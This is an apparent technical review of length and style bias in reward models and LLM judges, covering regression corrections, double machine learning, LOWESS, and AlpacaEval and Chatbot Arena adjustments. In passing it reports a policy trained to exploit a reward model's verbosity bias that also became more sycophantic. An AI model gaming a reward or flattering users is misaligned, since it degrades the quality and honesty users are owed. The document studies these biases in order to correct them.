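Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods for separating length from quality often "overcorrect" and harm later performance. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes. The subtracted coefficient may be too large for the policy that trains on the reward, or the subtraction may remove a part of the characteristic that carries real information about quality. To tell these apart, they propose scaling the subtraction by fractions between 0 and 1 and checking whether any fraction improves the true reward. A smaller fraction can fix the first problem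 but generally not the second. The test requires the true reward or a trustworthy substitute.

### A bias that leaves no correlation

If α = −β, the observed slope is zero. Suppose each extra 100 words makes a response 0.3 points worse for readers, while the reward model adds 0.3 points for the extra length. The score is then u, which has no trend in length, so the correction changes nothing.

The ranking can still be wrong. Suppose a 300-word answer has a u of 0.5 and a 100-word answer has a u of 0. Their content components are −0.4 and −0.3, so the short answer is slightly better, but the model scores the long one half a point higher. The formula for γ now divides by zero, because no multiple of a flat line can remove a bias that changes with length.

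In one test of the method, Huang and colleagues counted how many preferences the correction reversed in each reward model, and found fewer reversals in models whose scores were less correlated with length. They take this as a sign that the correction leaves unbiased models alone. In the straight-line model, however, the size of the correction depends on |α + β|. The correction would therefore be small both for a reward model with no bias when quality is unrelated to length, and for a reward model whose bias offsets a real relationship between quality and length.

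### A second bias that travels with the first

Even when quality is unrelated to length, the fitted slope can be wrong because of another bias. Suppose the score also contains β₂c₂, where c₂ is the number of bullet points, and that an extra 100 words comes with δ more bullet points on average. A regression on length alone then has the slope

α + β₁ + β₂δ

The last term is *omitted-variable bias*. It arises when a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with an included variable. The included variable's estimated effect then reflects both variables.

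Let α = 0, β₁ = 0.1, β₂ = 0.05 and δ = 2. The fitted slope is 0.2, twice the true length bias. The correction still works for typical texts. A 300-word answer with six bullet points scores 0.4 points too high relative to a 100-word answer with two, and the correction removes exactly 0.4. But if neither answer has any bullet points, the longer one scores only 0.2 points too high. The correction still removes 0.4, which leaves the longer answer 0.2 points too low.

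The sign of δ affects whether the correction removes too much or too little. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the poster averaged 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not. If a reward model favours such agreement, β₂ is positive and δ is negative. The fitted slope then understates the length bias, so a correction based on it removes too little.

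A regression on both characteristics separates β₁ from β₂, provided that quality is unrelated to either characteristic and the two are not perfectly correlated. If quality is related to them, each coefficient again mixes quality with bias. Lamparth and colleagues note that removing linear terms one after another gives the same result as removing them together, as long as the coefficients are not re-estimated on the changed reward. Correcting for length alone and then for bullet points alone is different because the second coefficient is estimated on the changed reward. In the example, the first step leaves a penalty on length, and the second step does not remove it.

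### Adjusting for measured content

Quality itself can be the missing variable. If long answers score higher partly because they contain more correct facts, an analyst can count those facts and compare answers that contain the same number.

| Correct facts | Words | Score | After full length correction | After correction for length at fixed content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
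| 2 | 200 | 1.2 | −0.16 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 300 | 2.6 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 400 | 2.8 | 0.08 | 2.0 |

Across all four answers, the score rises by 0.68 points per 100 words. Subtracting this increase ranks the shortest answer, which has two facts, above the longest, which has six. Among answers with the same number of facts, the score rises by only 0.2 points per 100 words. Subtracting this smaller increase instead gives answers with the same number of facts equal scores and keeps the score difference between answers with two facts and those with six.

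*Partially linear regression* generalises this comparison. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, write it as

Y = θD + g(X) + ε

In the present setting Y is the score, D is the length, X is the measured content and ε is whatever remains. The function g may have any shape, but length enters as a straight line. One way to find θ has three steps:

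1. Predict the score from the content, and keep the difference between the actual and predicted scores.
2. Predict the length from the content, and keep the corresponding difference.
3. Regress the first difference on the second.

For each number of facts in the table, the scores are 0.1 points above or below their average, and the lengths are 50 words above or below theirs. The slope is 0.1 points per 50 words, or 0.2 per 100. If g is linear as well, these steps give the same coefficient as an ordinary regression on length and content together, by a standard theorem.

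*Double machine learning* uses flexible prediction methods in the first two steps, so the content measure can consist of many variables or even text. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) introduced it with two safeguards. Because the last step uses differences from both predictions, small errors in either one have almost no direct effect on θ. The method also uses *cross-fitting*, which predicts each part of the data with models trained on the other parts. This prevents a model from memorising the scores it has to predict.

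The predictions still have to be accurate. A common sufficient condition is that their errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of observations. With 10,000 responses, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, in suitable units. The remaining error in θ behaves like a product of two prediction errors, so it stays below about 0.01, or n^(−1/2), the usual scale of sampling error. Ahrens and colleagues warn that no known method reaches this rate for a function of many variables without some simplifying structure. In their reanalysis of an online labour market, which adjusted for the text of job descriptions, different reasonable prediction methods gave substantially different estimates.

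### When the adjusted coefficient is the bias

The coefficient θ equals β only if, among texts with the same measured content, length is unrelated to any remaining differences in quality. This replaces mean independence with a similar assumption within each group. The new assumption is often more plausible, since a good content measure accounts for the most obvious reason longer answers are better, but it can't be tested with the scores either. Ahrens and colleagues state that the method cannot replace careful reasoning about such assumptions.

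The overlap condition also requires length to vary among texts with the same content. Using the full text as X violates this condition, even though it seems the safest choice, because the full text determines its own length. The second step would then predict length perfectly, leaving no variation in length for the third step to use. A usable measure has to keep everything that matters for quality but discard enough of the wording for length to vary.

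A single coefficient can correct every text only if the bias is also the same at every level of content. *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the coefficient can still be interpreted when the additive form fails. It is then a kind of average effect, weighted toward the content levels where length varies most. If the reward model gives 0.1 points per 100 words to essays and 0.5 to short factual answers, subtracting an average of 0.3 corrects the essays too much and the short answers too little.

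*Play Favorites* (2025) applies a related adjustment to real scores, although its aim is to test whether language models favour their own outputs when they act as judges. It compares the judges' scores with human ratings of the same responses and adds a separate length term for each judge. The scores were positively related to length, both overall and on each dimension of quality, but including length hardly changed the estimates of self-preference. The paper also fitted flexible curves, so it did not have to assume a straight-line relation between judge and human scores.

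The human ratings take the place of X in this design, and *Play Favorites* acknowledges that they may not perfectly represent quality. Using another language model's ratings instead can be circular. Suppose the measured content is the true content plus k points per 100 words, because the model that measures it also gives longer responses higher ratings. The adjusted coefficient is then β − k. If both models have the same bias, k = β, so the estimate is zero and the correction removes none of the bias.

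### What a noisy content measure leaves behind

Random errors in the content measure cause a different problem. Express quality and length in units of their standard deviations, let ρ be the correlation between them, and let the score be quality plus β times length. Let λ be the *reliability* of the content measure, meaning the share of its variance that reflects true quality. A linear regression of the score on length and measured content gives length the coefficient

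β + ρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²)

The second term is zero when the measure is perfect (λ = 1) and equals ρ, its value without adjustment, when the measure is all noise (λ = 0). For ρ = 0.5, the term is 0.125 at a reliability of 0.8 and 0.29 at a reliability of 0.5, so a measure that is half signal still leaves more than half of the original error. This error arises because, among texts with the same measured content, the longer ones still tend to have better true content.

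Collecting more responses does not shrink this term. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, studied the same problem in psychology, where researchers often claim that one trait predicts an outcome even after controlling for another. The rate of false findings was highest when samples were large and measures were moderately reliable, approaching 100 percent in some cases. A large sample makes the leftover association easier to detect, and so easier to mistake for a real effect.

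Imperfect adjustment is usually still better than none. Zhang and Lee (2024) show in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* that imperfect adjustment reduces bias in many realistic settings with a two-valued treatment, such as a text with or without a feature. *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (2025) describes when the remaining bias is small. For rewards, it is small if the unmeasured part of the content has little effect on the score, or if length is only weakly related to that part once the measured part is known.

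In an experiment with text classifiers in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017), adjusting for a perfectly recorded confounder raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.79 to 0.85. The score fell quickly as the experimenters added errors to the record, at rates of up to 20 percent.

### A simulated length weight of zero

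*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) applies double machine learning to a simulated reward model with a length bias. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of a response's content, C, and its length. Human preference is 2C plus noise, so length has no effect on it. The reward model sees the length and a noisy measure of C. An ordinary regression of preference on both gives length a weight of about 0.53. Fokoué reports that the causal version of the model gives length a weight of about zero, so padding a response no longer raises its reward.

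The 0.53 is the error from using a noisy measure of C. Fokoué attributes it to the common cause, engagement, but a common cause alone would not produce it. If the model had C itself as an input, the regression would give length a weight of zero, however strongly engagement linked length and C.

The zero is harder to explain as an estimate of the weight on length. Fokoué describes the procedure as removing what length predicts in both Ĉ and the preference. Regressing what remains of the preference on what remains of Ĉ gives the weight on *content*. To estimate the weight on length, one would have to remove what content predicts in both length and the preference.

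In a small version of the simulation, engagement, the separate causes of content and length, and the measurement noise all have variance 1, and C and L are each the sum of engagement and their own cause. An ordinary regression then gives 1.2Ĉ + 0.4L. Fokoué's steps give the same weight for content, and the steps for length give the same weight for length. With linear relations like these, double machine learning does not improve on ordinary regression, and it cannot correct for the noise in Ĉ.

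A reward of 1.2Ĉ has a length weight of zero only because it leaves length out. The zero appears to be imposed rather than estimated, because Fokoué justifies it by saying that length has no effect on preference "by construction" and plots estimated length weights only for the standard model.

Leaving length out may still be sensible when the aim is to avoid rewarding padding. Doing so makes the ranking of existing responses less accurate, since length helps to predict the content that Ĉ measures badly. But the decision relies on knowing beforehand that length has no effect of its own on preference, which is true in the simulation because Fokoué designed it that way.

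In another simulation in the same paper, the true effect is 0.5 and the model has an error-free measure of the confounder. Ordinary regression misses the effect by about 0.31 at every sample size from 100 to 1,600, partly because the confounder's effect is nonlinear. Double machine learning comes within 0.002. The earlier simulation uses the same method but doesn't give it an accurate measure of the variable it needs to adjust for.

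## Is quality in fact independent of length and style?

A test of mean independence needs a measure of quality other than the reward model's own score, such as correctness or an expert's checklist.

Researchers on length bias disagree about what such a test would find. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes the preference for long responses to spurious correlations in the training data. Annotators may unconsciously associate length with quality, and the reward model then favors verbosity over substance. On this view, length is a surface feature and should not affect the reward. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) objects that forcing quality and length to be unrelated is "not always reasonable", because length can be part of what the user asked for. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in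 RLHF* (2025) proposes a length correction but leaves open whether human preferences are really uncorrelated with length, since thorough explanations usually get higher ratings than brief, vague ones.

These views are partly about different questions. Someone can hold that padding is worthless and still expect long responses to be better on average, because they tend to contain more information. If they are better on average, quality is not mean-independent of length.

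### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the judged quality of a response into two parts. *Desirability* is the probability that a judge accepts the response. It covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and by definition it does not depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length. They hypothesize that judged quality rises with the sum of the two.

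To test this, GPT-4 answered the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, first normally and then under prompts meant to change one part while leaving the other alone. GPT-4 also judged each altered answer against a normal one, so altered answers would win 50 percent of the time if the change made no difference.

One alteration repeated the same answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information. The repeated answers won less than half of their comparisons. Another gave the model instructions to be verbose and fill the answer with trivia and tangents. These answers had about as much information mass as the normal ones by Hu and colleagues' measure, but they won far less than half of their comparisons.

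Hu and colleagues varied the amount of information in answers by asking for concise or detailed ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, the concise answers won 16 percent of comparisons and the detailed ones 66 percent. When 25 people with expertise in language models compared the same answers, the figures were 11 and 62 percent, so the people penalised brevity even more than GPT-4 did.

Extra text alone does not make an answer win comparisons, at least when GPT-4 is the judge. Llama3-8B, a weaker judge, gave the pasted answers a much higher win rate. Ten reward models also scored detailed answers above normal ones, and normal ones above concise ones. The prompts changed both information and length, so we can't tell from this result which one the models respond to.

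Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write answers in five ranges of length and compared them with its normal answers, which average 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Win rate | Entropy (information mass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 364 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 414 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 435 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 447 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 456 |

Information mass rises throughout, but the win rate falls in the last range. Hu and colleagues suggest that excessive length lowers desirability, for example by making an answer less consistent. If so, average desirability varies with length even though it is defined without reference to length. Neither part of judged quality, desirability or information mass, would be mean-independent of length.

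### What entropy and GPT-4 can establish

Hu and colleagues measure information mass by *conditional entropy*, or how unpredictable a response is given the prompt. A repeated paragraph adds almost no information mass because it is easy to predict. But unpredictable text isn't necessarily useful. An invented date can be as hard to predict as the correct one, and an irrelevant anecdote can have as much conditional entropy as an answer to the question.

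The verbose answers had entropy close to normal, although much of their content was irrelevant. Hu and colleagues attribute these answers' losses to low desirability, which they manipulate through prompts but do not measure separately. Any change in the win rate that entropy does not explain can therefore count as a change in desirability, which makes the two-part formula hard to refute.

Hu and colleagues define quality as what the judge prefers, so GPT-4's verdicts cannot show whether the extra information deserves its reward. A judge that overvalues detail would produce the same win rates as one that values it correctly.

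In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) find such overvaluation in models that compare two answers to a question about an image. They asked GPT-4o to pick the more informative answer from the text alone, then checked which answer human annotators had preferred. In one benchmark, people preferred the less informative answer in 32 percent of pairs. As a judge, GPT-4o was 59 percentage points less accurate on those pairs than on the rest. Making the answers equally long reduced the gap only to 45 points. The judging models often answered correctly when asked the question directly, but still chose the detailed wrong answer when judging.

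People preferred the more informative answer in 68 percent of pairs, so informativeness is correlated with quality as people assessed it. But the judges rewarded informativeness far too much, and correcting for length would leave most of that excess reward in the content component.

Human judges are not a neutral standard either. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation to an answer raised participants' ratings and confidence, whether or not the answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, the explanation made participants less accurate.

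How we interpret one of Hu and colleagues' comparisons also depends on the standard we choose. A widely used statistical adjustment for length raised the win rate of the concise answers from 16 to 35 percent, further from the 11 percent they received from human judges. Hu and colleagues regard this as a failure of the adjustment, but someone who thinks the human judges shared the length bias could regard it as an improvement.

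### Correctness often falls with length

Correctness is a firmer standard, and longer responses often do worse on it. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), a model wrote biographies of different requested lengths. About 94.5 percent of its factual statements were true at 100 words, 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at around 500. For descriptions of other subjects, the share fell from 98.1 percent at 100 words to 96.9 percent at 500.

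Whether this makes the longer biographies worse depends on what the reader needs. Suppose a biography contains one factual statement per ten words. The 100-word version has about 9.5 true statements and 0.5 false ones, and the 500-word version has about 45 true and 5 false. A reader who wants coverage gains from the longer version, but one who will repeat every statement in print may not.

On problems with a single right answer, longer responses are often more likely to be wrong. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that incorrect responses were significantly longer than correct ones in all four combinations of model and dataset it tested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports the same pattern for nearly all the models it examined. The pattern also appears well below the maximum response length, so truncated responses cannot be the only cause.

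Question difficulty confounds the relation between length and correctness, because harder problems tend to produce both longer responses and more mistakes. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) controls for difficulty by comparing correct and incorrect responses to the same question. Shorter responses were still more likely to be correct for models trained to reason at length, but there was no stable relation for other models. A correction fitted to responses from one kind of model may therefore rest on a false assumption when applied to another, even on the same questions.

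Length can also affect how well people use an answer. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants judged answers from a language model, some of which were wrong. For the wrong answers, the estimated probability that a participant responded correctly was 25 percent when the answer was short, 54 percent when it was medium and 31 percent when it was long. If quality includes letting readers notice mistakes, it peaks at medium length and so is not a linear function of length.

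### Medical checklists reward coverage

Tasks that require many separate points give the opposite result. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored answers to clinical cases against criteria written by physicians. They asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 cases. The median length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for one model and from 824 to 2,519 for the other. Both models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose with length by an average of 0.058 per 1,000 characters.

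Zhao and colleagues note that this slope combines the effects of length and content, because a model asked for detail adds medical content as well as words. When they subtracted the slope from the scores of ten models, the ranking did not change on cases built from real laboratory records and changed somewhat on standardised ones. They rightly present this as a sensitivity analysis rather than a removal of bias, since part of what they subtracted may be content the physicians asked for.

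HealthBench, another medical benchmark with checklists, has a similar adjustment. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a deduction for each character beyond 2,000, with a higher rate on the Hard set of prompts than on the Professional set. On a 100-point scale, a 4,000-character answer loses 15.7 points on the Hard set and 5.9 on the Professional set.

On the Professional set, *MDIA* (2026) found that answers from its own system scored worst when they were shorter than 2,000 characters. They averaged 0.47, compared with 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. The short answers had left out required points. Beyond 5,000 characters, the length deduction outweighed any further gain.

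Checklists may exaggerate the value of length, because a longer answer has more chances to mention a required item and may lose no points for the extra material. Clinicians' overall preferences are less consistently tied to length. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), clinicians favored the longer answer in 88.9 percent of decisive verdicts on spine and orthopaedic cases, but in 64.3 percent in a cohort covering general medicine and obesity. *MedArena* (2026) estimated a small positive association between length and clinicians' choices, with a confidence interval that included zero. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred clinical answers were longer, but preference was negatively associated with the measures most important for safety. A length bonus learned from such preferences could raise the score of an answer that a safety reviewer would reject.

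### Votes on length and formatting

General preference data usually favour longer responses. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgements, the preferred response was 3.6 percent longer in the multilingual part and 8.7 to 19.4 percent longer in the others. *WorldPM* (2025) found that longer replies on the StackExchange forums tended to get more votes. *ProDS* (2025) reports the opposite on the WizardLM test prompts, where the responses GPT-4 preferred were 7 percent shorter.

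Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. After they adjusted for which models wrote the answers and for other measured features, a difference of one standard deviation in length was associated with 8.3 percent higher odds of winning. The figure was 44.6 percent among answers of below-median length and 6.3 percent among longer ones. This fits the idea that extra text helps most when an answer is still incomplete, but doesn't prove it.

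The value of formatting varied with the task. Code blocks were associated with 13.1 percent higher odds on coding requests and 6.1 percent lower odds on writing requests. The average association over all tasks was close to zero, so looking only at the average would suggest that code blocks don't matter. Tasks were classified roughly, using keywords in the prompt.

Zilinskas and colleagues then asked whether adjusting for presentation brings the ranking of models closer to their measured capability. They compared the 38 models they could with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language.

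If presentation were pure bias, we would expect the adjustment to raise this correlation. The change from the formatting adjustment was too small to distinguish from zero, and a capability index doesn't measure how clearly a model writes. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the adjusted votes track quality better. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating bias from quality would take an experiment that changes presentation while keeping content fixed.

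### Short responses that side with the user

Lamparth and colleagues found that responses endorsing a Reddit poster were shorter than those that did not, but this finding concerns a different aspect of quality, honesty. Other users had judged every poster to be at fault, so an endorsement is probably flattery rather than an honest opinion. A language model labelled each response as endorsing the poster or not. Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter after adjustment (95 percent confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0) and 73.3 characters shorter in a simpler analysis that did not adjust for the prompt.

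The eight models that wrote the responses also gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the poster was at fault. Open-ended responses were 15 characters shorter on average when the verdict cleared the poster, but the interval ran from 30.3 characters shorter to 0.3 longer, so there was no reliable link. The verdict and the endorsement label agreed on only 72 percent of responses. Because the verdict came from a separate query, only the endorsement label describes the text whose length Lamparth and colleagues measured.

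If endorsement is a fault, the longer responses were better in this respect, and a correction that assumes independence would remove part of an advantage they deserved. But the data are observational, and a response that disagrees with someone may need more room to explain why. Longer responses also don't always do better in this respect. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward verbosity also became more sycophantic.

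### Why the answer depends on the prompt

Most of these differences can be explained by what the prompt requires. A request for a date needs only a few words, and anything more is at best harmless. A request to interpret a laboratory report needs several findings and recommendations, so quality rises with length until the response has covered them. If the user asks for at most 150 words, quality can drop abruptly at word 151 even when the content stays the same, because length is then part of quality.

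These differences can cancel when averaged over many prompts, as in the earlier example of prompts that ask for detail and prompts that ask for brevity. Because the best length varies with the prompt, some reward models keep a reward for length that depends on the prompt.

Ordinary reward models may make little use of the prompt when they reward length. Cai and colleagues trained six such models on human preferences and tested them on pairs of responses, then repeated the test with each prompt replaced by a placeholder or an unrelated prompt. The models chose the same response in 85 to 92 percent of cases, and their scores still rose strongly with length. In another test, both responses addressed the request but only one met a stated length limit. All the models chose the one that met the limit about half the time.

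For these models, a bias term that does not depend on the prompt looks like a reasonable approximation. The same evidence does not support mean independence, which is an assumption about the quality of the responses. Length affects quality for a reader who sets a limit of 150 words.

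## How well does subtracting the bias from finished scores work?

No single length correction can be right for every prompt, because the relation between quality and length varies across prompts. A single correction may still make a reward model more useful on average. Huang and colleagues extensively tested one that needs only scored responses and their lengths, with no retraining or new labels. It can process 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor.

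### From local averages to LOWESS

The simplest version uses local averages to correct a comparison between two responses. It averages the scores of all responses whose length is within d characters of the first response's length, and does the same for the second. It then subtracts the difference between these averages from the difference between the two responses' scores.

Suppose a response of 2,000 characters scores 3.0 and one of 800 characters scores 2.5. If responses near 2,000 characters average 2.2 and those near 800 average 1.5, subtracting these averages turns the longer response's lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.2.

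A wide window mixes responses with different amounts of bias, while a narrow one may contain too few responses. Huang and colleagues set d to the average length difference between paired responses, and leave a pair uncorrected if a window holds fewer than ten responses. Their main method replaces the fixed window with locally weighted regression. For each response, it has three steps:

1. Select a fixed fraction f of the dataset, choosing the responses closest in length. Let D be the distance to the farthest of them.
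2. Give a response at distance h the weight (1 − (h/D)³)³. One at half the maximum distance gets 0.67, and one at nine tenths gets 0.02.
3. Fit a weighted straight line of score against length, and read off its value at the length of interest.

Together, these values form a curve that can bend. LOWESS, a robust version of the method, reduces the influence of outliers. It measures each response's distance e from the curve and finds the median distance s. Each response gets an extra weight of (1 − (e/6s)²)², or zero if e is more than 6s. A response at three times the median distance from the curve keeps 56 percent of its weight. LOWESS refits the curve with the combined weights, and Huang and colleagues generally repeat this three times. The corrected score is the original score minus the final curve's value for that response.

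Robust weighting requires a slightly stronger assumption than mean independence. Suppose there is no length bias. Most long responses are a little better than short ones, but a few fail so badly that the averages are equal. LOWESS gives the failures little weight, so its curve rises with length and the correction penalises the good long responses. Full independence would prevent this error, because the scores at every length would have the same distribution apart from a shift.

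### A fixed penalty per character

The most common alternative subtracts a constant amount per character. Huang and colleagues test a penalty of 0.001, so 1,000 extra characters lower the score by one point. This method assumes that the bias is linear in length and that the user already knows the slope, so it estimates nothing from the scores and doesn't need quality to be independent of length.

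Reward models have no common scale, so a single slope for the length penalty rarely suits all of them. When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank language models, the penalty had no effect with one reward model and made the ranking worse with another. The size of the correction also depends on how much the paired responses differ in length. About 60 percent of the pairs in RewardBench differ by less than 600 characters, compared with fewer than 40 percent in AlpacaEval, so the same penalty changes the AlpacaEval margins more.

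### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Some corrections apply to comparisons between language models instead of individual scores. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, predict the judge's preferences with a logistic regression:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

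The tanh function levels off, so the effect of extra length does too. The instruction term accounts for some tasks being harder for the baseline than others. Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero to get the corrected win rate, which predicts how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Each model has its own φ and its own model term. If a model writes longer and better answers on average, the model term can hold that advantage, so the model doesn't have to lose all credit for it. The independence assumption applies among one model's answers. After allowing for the instruction, the answers that are unusually long compared with the baseline's must not be better for some other reason. Dubois and colleagues also decide in advance that any effect of length on the verdict is undesirable, including the effect of useful detail.

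To show what happens when this assumption fails, they cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, so that short answers were almost always bad. Without a safeguard, the regression attributed the short answers' losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. Penalizing large values of φ lowered the adjusted win rate to 12.2 percent.

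*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method also needs each model to produce both long and short answers, and that AlpacaEval does not check this. If all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, its win rate at equal length is an extrapolation.

In ordinary use, the correction makes the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When one GPT-4 model was asked to be concise or verbose, its win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent before correction, but only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent after. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). Corrected scores still depend somewhat on length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a model whose corrected win rate ranged from 23 to 29 percent when only the requested length changed.

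### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models with a Bradley-Terry regression on people's votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds terms to this regression for answer length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each term uses the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. Before a further normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33.

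Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. This looks like omitted-variable bias, with the coefficient for lists including some of the effect of length.

Quality could distort the length coefficient in the same way. LMSYS acknowledges that length and substance may be positively correlated, and gives the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Arena's later *sentiment control* extension comes with the same caveat, that positive sentiment may be correlated with answer quality.

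Like AlpacaEval's correction, style control gives each model its own quality term. But it uses the same style coefficients for all models and prompts, so it also assumes that style has the same effect everywhere. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a return to the standard Bradley-Terry ranking for answers that use web search, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

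### Gains on RewardBench

Huang and colleagues could not use AlpacaEval's regression as a general correction, because it requires data on which model wrote each response and which instruction the response answers. They tested LOWESS, which requires neither, on 33 reward models with RewardBench's 2,985 labelled pairs. The benchmark averages a reward model's accuracy over four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

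LOWESS alone raised the average score by 2.93 points. LOWESS applied after the fixed penalty raised it by 3.11, the paper's headline result. Five reward models scored lower with the first method and four with the second, by about one point at worst.

It is unclear why the combination did better. A locally fitted straight line reproduces any straight line exactly, so LOWESS should fit the penalty as part of the length trend and remove it. The residuals and robust weights would then be the same with or without the penalty, so by their published descriptions the two methods should give identical corrected scores. The gap presumably comes from some other detail of the implementation, and 2.93 is the safer figure for what the regression achieves.

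LOWESS alone reduced the average absolute rank correlation between score and length from 0.293 to 0.023, while the fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.209. A correlation near zero does not show that the removed trend was bias.

Varying f from 0.1 to 1.0 made little difference, with the average gain staying between 2.68 and 2.96 points. A few hundred responses were enough for an improvement. The local-average version was less stable. In a further test on 46 models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which can also serve as reward models, it lowered one model's score from 71.5 to 49.9.

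Correcting for markdown formatting instead of length gave an average gain of 1.86 points. Correcting for both gave 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two features are correlated or because the distance measure weights them equally.

### Rankings and preference training

In a second test, Huang and colleagues ranked 184 language models by the scores that eight reward models gave their answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. Correcting the scores with LOWESS generally brought the rankings closer to those of length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, about as well as AlpacaEval's own regression did. The ranking from one corrected reward model had a rank correlation of 0.975 with length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.951 with the August 2024 Arena ranking.

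Agreement with length-controlled AlpacaEval partly shows that two length corrections have similar effects. The ordinary Arena ranking is better evidence, because it comes from people's votes without adjustment for length. But voters may also reward length too much.

The third test used corrected scores for training. For about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five responses from a language model, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair. Huang and colleagues trained the language model on these pairs with DPO, which learns from preferences without a separate reinforcement learning stage. They tried two language models with two reward models each. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates and average response lengths in characters.

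| Language model and reward model | Win rate, original scores | Win rate, LOWESS | Length, original scores | Length, LOWESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

Win rates rose by 7 to 10 points and responses became shorter. The fixed penalty achieved much of this improvement, for example 48.4 percent for Llama with GRM.

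These win rates again rely on a measure that adjusts for length, unlike eight other benchmarks, which include tests of knowledge and mathematics. Training on the original scores lowered average performance on those eight, most severely for Gemma with FsfairX, where it fell from 63.7 to 55.3. Both LOWESS and the penalty reduced these losses, which suggests that they did more than produce responses of the length that scores well on AlpacaEval.

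### Why better accuracy does not establish independence

A correction improves accuracy if it fixes more rankings than it breaks. Suppose it reverses 15 of every 100 pairs, always in favour of the shorter response. Accuracy rises by three points if the shorter response is better in nine of those 15 pairs, and falls by three if it is better in only six. The change in accuracy depends on which response is labelled better in the reversed pairs, and the correction can help even if quality is strongly related to length.

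RewardBench is such a case, because its labels favour the shorter response more often than the longer one, and do so for 90 percent of pairs in the hard chat category. Reward models with a stronger preference for length tended to gain more in that category, with a correlation of 0.76. These gains are good evidence that the models favoured long responses more than the labels justified.

But the same labels contradict independence. If it held, subtracting exactly the full curve would be best, but subtracting more worked better.

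*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives an example where removing the whole trend with length would remove a lot of real quality. It examines a critic, a model that scores another model's attempts during training. Over 16,384 attempts, the critic's average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth to 0.13 at the maximum length, and accuracy fell slightly more, from 0.92 to 0.14. Subtracting the average score at each length would give a typical short attempt and a typical maximum-length attempt the same corrected score, even though the short one was far more likely to be correct.

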